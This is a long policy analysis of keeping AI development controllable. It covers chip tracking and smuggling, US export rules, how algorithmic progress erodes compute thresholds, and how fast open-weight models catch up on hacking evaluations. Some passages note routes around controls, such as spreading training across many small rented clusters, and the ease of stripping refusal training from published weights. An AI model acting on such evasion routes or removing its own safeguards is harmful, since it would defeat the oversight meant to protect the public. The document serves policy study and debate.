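Barnett's table also marks which pathways may cause others. Suppose someone finds a way to defeat chip monitoring while the regime is in force. The United States and China lose confidence in the inspections and stop admitting each other's inspectors. Neither can then be sure the other is enforcing the limits on research, and those limits collapse. Algorithms improve until a developer can train a dangerous model below the cap or on hidden chips, and eventually somebody steals or publishes it. If the model can do AI research, the limits become even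 harder to restore.

Governments could still repair the first two failures with better monitoring and renewed diplomacy, but they could not undo the spread of a better algorithm. The later part of the chain could also happen without anyone breaking a treaty, because no government restricts this research today.

Barnett gives no probabilities for the five links in this chain. If each had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 33 per cent. But according to his table, eight of the other fourteen pathways may directly cause the development of a dangerous model.

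### How far the analysis holds up

Barnett gives no method for assigning his ratings, and his hardware rating doesn't quite match his text. He writes that widespread proliferation of chips "might be effectively irreversible", but in his table he rates it only as difficult to reverse. He also gives no numerical threshold for any pathway, such as how many missing chips would be too many.

The vagueness matters most in the definition of a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock report that engineers at some frontier laboratories say current AI systems write a significant majority of the code used to create the next generation. If that counts as substantial help, and the next generations lead to a catastrophic model, developers have already trained a model that meets the definition. If it doesn't, someone still has to specify how much help would count as substantial.

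Governments could also lose only part of this option. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, considers how long restraint could last if illicit research continued. At past rates of algorithmic progress, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, or AI researchers might speed it up. He guesses that a large coalition could hold development back for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. Scher and his co-authors think decades may be necessary, so governments could lose the ability to restrain AI for that long but still be able to do so for a shorter, useful period.

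Barnett writes about strong restraint, and he says his measures matter less to governments that rely mainly on legal liability or companies' own reports. But slowing or steering AI would need largely the same monitoring as halting it.

His most important inference is that governments should act early because they may not see the point of no return until they have passed it. Taken alone, this reasoning is too broad, because nobody can see such a point in advance for most technologies, and a government that applied it everywhere would restrict nearly all of them.

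The argument for urgency depends on how soon the point of no return is likely to come. Suppose a chip-tracking system takes three years to build, and the point of no return is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten years. A government that starts now has a 30 per cent chance of finishing too late, and one that starts in four years has a 70 per cent chance. If the range is a hundred years instead, the chances are 3 and 7 per cent, so the delay adds much less risk. Barnett's evidence for urgency consists of trends, such as growing chip stocks in smaller countries and published research on distributed training, which show the direction of change but not how much time a government has.

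The argument also needs a limit on cost, and here Barnett is on firmer ground. He recommends that governments:

- track existing chips and strengthen controls on smuggling;
- keep chip production concentrated, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment;
- fund research into ways of monitoring what chips are doing;
- require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles;
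- begin exchanging information with rivals, for instance about the locations of data centres.

These measures are modest compared with a halt, but some of the details are more demanding. He suggests that new chips should work only if they can securely confirm their location, and that governments should limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead. A university that wanted its own cluster would face that limit immediately, even if no one ever used the option to halt.

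### Building capacity without early restrictions

Winter and Bullock published *Radical Optionality* two months before Barnett's paper. They also want to keep choices open, but they worry more about governments that are unprepared than about chips that nobody can find. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. AI may bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
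2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what they will put at risk, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight will take years.

The third assumption is their answer to libertarians. They note that even people who think governments overregulated nuclear power don't want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons without interference. If the state will step in eventually, companies should prefer that it knows what it is doing.

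Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to keep their options open by gathering information, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, helping laboratories guard their weights and hiring far more experts. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium partly because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace it with federal rules.

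They reject the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which prohibits an activity until someone proves it safe. They argue that every revolutionary technology would fail that test and that restrictions can also do harm. They believe that obstacles to nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. They object less to the European Union's version, which considers the downsides of regulating as well as those of not regulating.

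Winter and Bullock also doubt that governments can predict technology well enough to write detailed rules in advance. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. This example is a stronger argument against fixed compute caps than against Barnett's immediate proposals, since a record of where the chips are would help with many different policies. But chip tracking also relies on a prediction, that dangerous AI will continue to need a lot of chips.

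It is harder to answer their doubt that restraint in democracies would do much good while authoritarian states carried on. Carlsmith shows that the answer depends on what a rival would do if it, too, could rely on restraint from the other side. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. Racing therefore lowers the risk by 10 points if the rival races, but raises it by 40 if the rival holds back. Each side then has good reason to hold back if it believes the other is doing so. This makes verification valuable, although verification wouldn't stop a leader who thought the risk was negligible.

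### The danger of the machinery itself

A government or coalition strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the current course is riskier. The evidence for that comparison is thin. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated several strategies for their risk of harmful lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship. They rated building an "Off Switch", the capacity to halt AI, and eventually halting as "Mid", the same as continued light regulation. They rated an American government project to dominate AI "High".

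Carlsmith worries less about domestic rules than about international ones. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve models without owning them. No neutral body can easily do that job between rival powers. Inspectors might need an American model's most valuable secrets to judge whether it was safe, and the US government would assume that any Chinese inspector would pass them on. To avoid this problem, the countries could merge their AI projects, or one dominant state could enforce the rules, but either approach would put enormous power in few hands.

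Limits on research trouble him more than limits on chips. A better algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and files, which makes it harder to detect than a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. To be highly confident that nobody was working on one, governments would need a surveillance apparatus that he calls "extremely scary in itself". The argument that governments could pass a point of no return without noticing also counts against parts of the regime it is supposed to justify, because this surveillance might become impossible to dismantle in the same way.

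*Plan A* draws the opposite conclusion about power. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan, in which several companies in several countries would scale up slowly so that no single company or country gains control. Rodriguez and Cox add that it would delay superintelligence until 2040 and keep the process reversible in the meantime. A race could also concentrate power, since the winner might gain a lasting military advantage. Whether a slowdown would do better depends on who runs it and whether anyone can remove them. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates and oversight divided among independent bodies, and on balance he still favours "building the brakes".

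Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because governments could misuse them. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The same powers might be necessary in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock would also require officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

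### Where the two programmes part

Both programmes include mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection and outside audits, and both require governments to understand the models better. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) argued that people who want stricter rules should still prefer his approach to the status quo. They probably should, as long as legislators don't use his approach as a reason to delay everything else.

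Winter and Bullock don't propose tracking chips, however, and they reject a treaty prohibiting frontier development both on its merits and as politically unrealistic. A government that followed only their advice might have an excellent agency but find that chips had already spread too widely to track, while one that followed only Barnett's might know where every chip was but lack the expertise to decide when to act. Simple tracking would fit Winter and Bullock's aim of giving governments better information without slowing innovation much, but limits on research and on who may buy chips would not.

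Bullock and Barnett disagree most about when a government should use the powers it has kept. Bullock wants it to regulate if and when extremely advanced systems exist, while Barnett wants it to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. A rule written in advance that takes effect at a set trigger could satisfy both. But the trigger would have to be a measurable sign that such a model was close, and Barnett doesn't think current benchmarks can provide one.

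## Measurements of chips and training compute

Rules based on training compute assume that governments can control chips more easily than anything else that goes into an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defends this assumption in detail. Unlike data, algorithms and weights, a chip is a physical object that somebody has to manufacture, ship and power.

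Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons for regulating through chips. Large training runs are detectable from the buildings and power they need. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep them from particular buyers. Computing power is quantifiable, so developers can report it and inspectors can check the figures. The supply chain is also concentrated, since a few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of the machines that print the circuits.

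Besides better algorithms, they worried that some specialised models might be dangerous without much compute, and that buyers shut out by controls would have reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. To protect privacy, they advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

### Who owns the chips

The largest owners' share of the world's AI computing power has grown. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most, mainly in chips it designed itself.

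But a small share of a large stock can still be a lot of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that rates each chip by its top speed relative to Nvidia's H100. That leaves over 4 million outside the five companies. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53 and in the vetoed SB 1047, needs only about 32,000. (An H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days.)

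Most of these chips are not training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A government with a register of chip owners would therefore know who could train a large model, but inspectors would still have to find out who was doing it. They could ask the cloud companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI.

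Nobody has an exact count of how many chips each company owns. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that money among them, then adjusts the results to fit what the companies say they spend on equipment. The resulting estimates are good enough to rank the owners but would not help an inspector find 32,000 missing chips. Governments could get better figures by asking for them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

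The stock is also growing so fast that a tracking scheme that started late could still soon cover most of it. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, a scheme that registered only new chips would cover about 60 per cent of the world's AI compute after one year and 84 per cent after two. The older chips would still be enough for hundreds of training runs of 10^26 operations, but they would make up a shrinking share of the compute a developer needs to stay at the frontier.

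### How far China's own production has come

If Epoch AI is right that some 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million in total, or roughly an eighth of the world's supply. Its own production is growing quickly. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a politician who opposes new export controls, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

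That is still a small amount by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. Six months of Huawei chips would come to less than 30 per cent of that, even on the generous assumption that each is as fast as an H100.

The Townhall writer blames the controls for Huawei's growth. In 1998 he voted for a law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar argument about chips, and adds that the controls have blocked any international agreement on AI safety, because none can work without China.

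Huawei's sales cannot show whether the controls caused its growth, because Beijing had its own reasons to want a domestic supplier. A separate Chinese supply chain would weaken Washington's leverage over China, but Beijing could still count the chips its own factories made. Control of the world's chips would then depend on two governments instead of one. The Cairo Review's point about cooperation therefore matters more for regulating frontier AI than the loss of market share does.

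### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smugglers have already weakened excludability. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them. The low and high estimates differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for some 40 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each.

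The evidence behind such estimates is indirect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this discrepancy consistent with smuggling, but customs officials can also misclassify goods, so it isn't proof. Individual cases are better documented. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025) reported that one group of smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that a member of the network admitted to smuggling at least $160 million of chips. Some buyers made little effort to hide their purchases, and C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to trace restricted chips to universities and research institutes.

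The largest suspected case of chip diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that a Chinese gaming firm set up in 2023. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, $4.6 billion would buy almost 150,000 H100s.

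The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June its agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed, according to the timeline in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list that month. The government did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to a listed company, until 23 November 2026.

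Officials became suspicious of Megaspeed within about a year of its founding and took roughly two more years to blacklist it. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reported that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings. The department says it followed proper procedure. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November, and when the allegations first appeared in 2025, Nvidia denied that the company had any ties to China, Shilov reported. In six other investigations, prosecutors have charged 17 people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips.

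### Chips that Washington agreed to sell or let China rent

The American government has also loosened its export controls on chips. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for certain chips, up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could allow exports of up to one million chips.

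Licensing records that a House committee chairman released on 19 November 2026 show a total close to that figure. By 11 May the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that sellers had sought permission for 3.4 million. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the approvals exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate of all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

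None of the approved chips had shipped as of May. Nvidia says it has "since stopped shipping" H200s to China, which could mean that some shipped later. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* repeats Reuters' caution that the number delivered was unclear. The approvals still show that a government can choose to give up control of chips, and on a larger scale than smugglers have probably managed.

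Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. From October 2023, American rules barred exports of advanced chips to third countries for Chinese companies, but did not expressly mention data centres that only rented computing power to them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined the top chip importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this gap, effective 19 November 2026. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group and can cover chips that are already installed. Operators already renting out more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.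 The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and files monthly reports, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

A court might not accept the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to say its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had lobbied for a bill to extend its authority. The department now claims that the ban already applied in 2023.

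By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Neither chamber had yet passed the final package, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely |
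| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by American and allied companies |

The first bill would give the restriction on renting a firmer legal basis. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would make its bans permanent. The second bill would bring governments closest to the chip tracking that Barnett's regime requires. The semiconductor industry's trade association called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has since announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install software that can report where its chips are. Commercial software may not stop a determined smuggler, but Nvidia's announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The third bill would protect the concentration of the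 supply chain. Lawmakers softened it so that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could apply for permission to service machines they had already sold.

### How quickly a compute threshold wears away

These controls limit how many chips a developer can get, so they become less effective if developers need fewer chips. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The range is wide mainly because researchers measured different things.

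The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 by how well they predicted ordinary text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which is a little less than a threefold reduction a year. Aaron Scher, one of Barnett's co-authors, compared models from 2023 to 2025 on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. He fitted a trend through the models that had reached each level of performance with the least training compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

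Scher's method counts gains from the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Predicting text barely measures these gains. His figures also describe how fast developers can catch up with a level someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because they can copy published methods.

The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to match, in a 90-day run, a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

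| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 16 times | 32,000 | 2,000 | 126 | 8 |
| 60 times | 32,000 | 540 | 9 | fewer than 1 |

To keep covering models of that capability, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10^24 after three years at the slowest rate, which is close to the compute DeepSeek used for R1. At the middle rate, they would have to lower it to about 2 × 10^22, which would cover people with eight chips.

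The rule on renting chips would also become less effective over time. A training run of 10^26 operations on 750 H100s now takes more than ten years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in about three years and five months a developer could match the result with a 90-day run on the same chips. If they became sixteen times as efficient each year, this would be possible in about 16 months.

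The table is not a reliable forecast, for three reasons. Its bottom right corner has a single chip doing the job in two weeks, which suggests that the sixtyfold rate can't last. A model that matches a larger one on benchmarks may also be worse at work the benchmarks don't cover. Finally, the calculation leaves out memory limits. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little to hold the weights of the top open models, and training needs much more memory than the weights alone.

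Developers who catch up cheaply often depend on the leader, for instance by training on a stronger model's answers, so someone has to do the large training run first. A government that prevented that run would also slow the followers, while one that acted after it would have to look for much smaller runs.

The table is too optimistic for regulators in one respect, because it assumes that chip performance stays fixed. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, but these were only about 800,000 chips, so each was equivalent to 2.5 H100s. With those chips, the 1,200 in the top row would fall to fewer than 500.

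### Training across many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips must combine their results frequently. Each chip uses part of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and the cluster merges these changes before the next step. Sending one terabyte of weights over an ordinary internet connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, so merging at every step would be far too slow. In distributed training, each site works alone for many steps between merges and compresses what it sends.

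Small models can be trained across distant sites with only a modest loss of speed. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on machines on three continents, and reported that they ran at 83 per cent of the speed they would have reached without communication delays. The figure was 96 per cent when all the machines were in the United States. But the run took only about 6 × 10^22 operations, and a frontier model has far more data to merge, so the result does not establish how much a run of 10^26 operations would slow down.

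Spreading training across many sites makes it much harder to detect from power use. A site with 32,000 H100s draws at least 20 megawatts, while a cluster of sixteen uses no more than a small business. The spending is harder to hide, because a developer would need 2,000 such clusters for a training run of 10^26 operations, and they would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices. Records of chip sales could reveal a purchase on that scale even if no single building looked suspicious.

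Better algorithms would remove that protection. After three years of progress at the slowest rate in the table, 75 of these clusters would be enough, and they would cost less than $40 million. Distributed training is therefore a limited problem while dangerous models remain expensive, but it would become serious if they became cheap. The rule on renting chips counts data centres that share a workload together, but a supplier needs a licence only if it knows, or has strong reason to think, that the chips are for a restricted customer. A developer who rented small numbers of chips from many companies under different names might escape notice.

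### What training thresholds leave out

A model can also gain capability after training, since the same model does better on many tasks if it has more time to think. OpenAI introduced o1, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, and a threshold applied to each model separately would miss the combined system.

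Lawyers would also have trouble defining training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, to repeat part of a run that crashed, or to keep updating a model that customers are already using. A model above the threshold might even produce a better design for a successor that falls below it. Legislators could answer each question, but states might answer differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

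This weakens training thresholds more than it weakens chip controls. Long reasoning and large groups of models also need computing power, and Barnett suggests that running them at a dangerous scale might be feasible only on large clusters that governments would already be monitoring. The rule on renting chips counts the computing power available to a customer, so a customer cannot evade it by switching from training models to running them.

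### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They estimate that only five to ten American firms operate at the frontier. These firms change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to revise the trigger less often. American law already treats some financial firms this way, because a bank's products change constantly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe one risky overnight.

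A law aimed at companies could also cover dangers that have little to do with any particular model. For example, a developer might let a rival state steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee had sabotaged its security systems.

A compute threshold that rises over time could identify much the same companies, since the largest developers still use enormous amounts of hardware. OpenAI's share of the world total at the end of 2025 was between 1.5 and 2.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly 50 to 70 times what a training run of 10^26 operations needs. Better algorithms let small developers match the capabilities of older models, but the leaders use the same improvements to go further. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set today. A fixed threshold would then cover too many models, so an agency would have to keep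 raising it to focus on the frontier.

An agency trying to contain a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering the compute threshold. If a model at today's frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, it stays just as dangerous when it costs a hundredth as much to train. Regulators can use chips to supervise the leading companies over the long term, because those companies' sites, suppliers and cloud contracts are all large. But chips can keep a particular capability out of everyone else's hands only temporarily, with estimates ranging from about a year to several.

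Regulating companies would not extend that time. A small developer that used better algorithms to match an older frontier model could stay far below $1 billion a year, as could a group that downloaded an open-weight model and trained it a little further.

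## Measurements of how fast capabilities reach open models

### Why followers catch up while leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer, including the leaders, can train a better model for the same money.

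The access effect can be fast. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling tenfold every two years, and a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train. A developer with $100 million could train a model with that capability after two years, and one with $10 million could do so after four. After those four years, a company that still spends $1 billion would have a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start.

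Most dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at the few companies that spend the most. Pilz and colleagues conclude that it is most important for these companies to test their models, share their findings and be careful about what they release. Regulating these companies first gives a government early warning of capabilities that many other people will have later.

There are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total, and similar tools might help someone develop a biological weapon. Developers may also overlook a danger until their model is in wide use. And if extra computing power stops helping with a task, the leaders slowly lose their advantage in it.

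Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that people can use only the models they train themselves. An open-weight release removes that limit, because anyone can use a model that one company paid to train. How soon a capability reaches the public then depends mainly on how far the best open developer trails the leading developers.

### How large the lag is

The capability lag is the time a capability takes to reach an open-weight model after first appearing in a leading closed one. Epoch AI estimates it with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate for hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The same month, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed one leading Chinese model (CAISI, 2026). The most recent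 estimate is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October.

| Who measured | Open-weight models | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
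| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's method is generous to open models. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not clearly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the data. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 in April 2026, just above GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5).

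Epoch AI gives two more reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) also suspects that open models generalise less well than their scores suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but Epoch AI's evidence also supports his view.

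AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier, so its lag on that test was longer than "4 to 7 months".

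AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. They were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which helps only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds.

Some tests show no lag. In November 2026 the security firm A Security tested several models on web applications in which it had planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, matching or beating all five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm ran the models inside its own product, and none of the closed models came from Anthropic, so the result is weak evidence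 about the frontier.

All these figures measure past lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June 2026, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60. The lag shows when the leading closed models were at 51, but not when an open model will reach 60, which may take longer if the leaders have just made an unusually large jump.

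Capabilities also move onto smaller machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Even GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights, would fit in the memory of eight H100s at one byte per weight. That is half the cluster size at which Barnett's regime would begin monitoring.

### A forecast that has come due

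The lag can be checked by seeing when an open-weight model matches Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026).

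The first candidate was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July. In joint testing by the British and American institutes, it completed the network attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). TechInformed confirmed that Moonshot later released the weights, which means an open-weight model has completed the attack that Mythos Preview completed in April, though only once.

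Kimi K3 still trailed the two best closed models, which had completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its one success in ten attempts is also weak evidence, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to above 40 per cent. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the leading models did so for about 20 flaws on average.

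GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, came closer. Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that open models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on the same Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but reporting that a free model nearly matches its own does little to promote Anthropic's model.

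Other evidence is less clear. Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and verifying flaws than at complete attacks, according to KrASIA. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would put the model, launched in August, level with the best models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Overall, the forecast came true for building exploits, at the short end of the range. Kimi K3's single success at carrying out a whole attack on a network supports a much weaker claim.

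The leading models had improved further by then. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of that result. No security staff were watching the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. If an open model follows four to seven months after AISI's announcement, it will appear between April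 and July 2027.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

The published comparisons can understate how useful open models are to criminals. Both institutes turn off the safeguards on closed models to measure their full capabilities, but the versions customers use refuse many of the same requests. An open model that is six months behind may therefore still be the strongest one an attacker can get help from.

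AISI points out that once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall the model, watch for misuse, ban users or repair a failed safeguard. The remaining safeguards are mostly the refusals the developer trained into the model, and AISI says anyone with the weights can often easily reverse that training.

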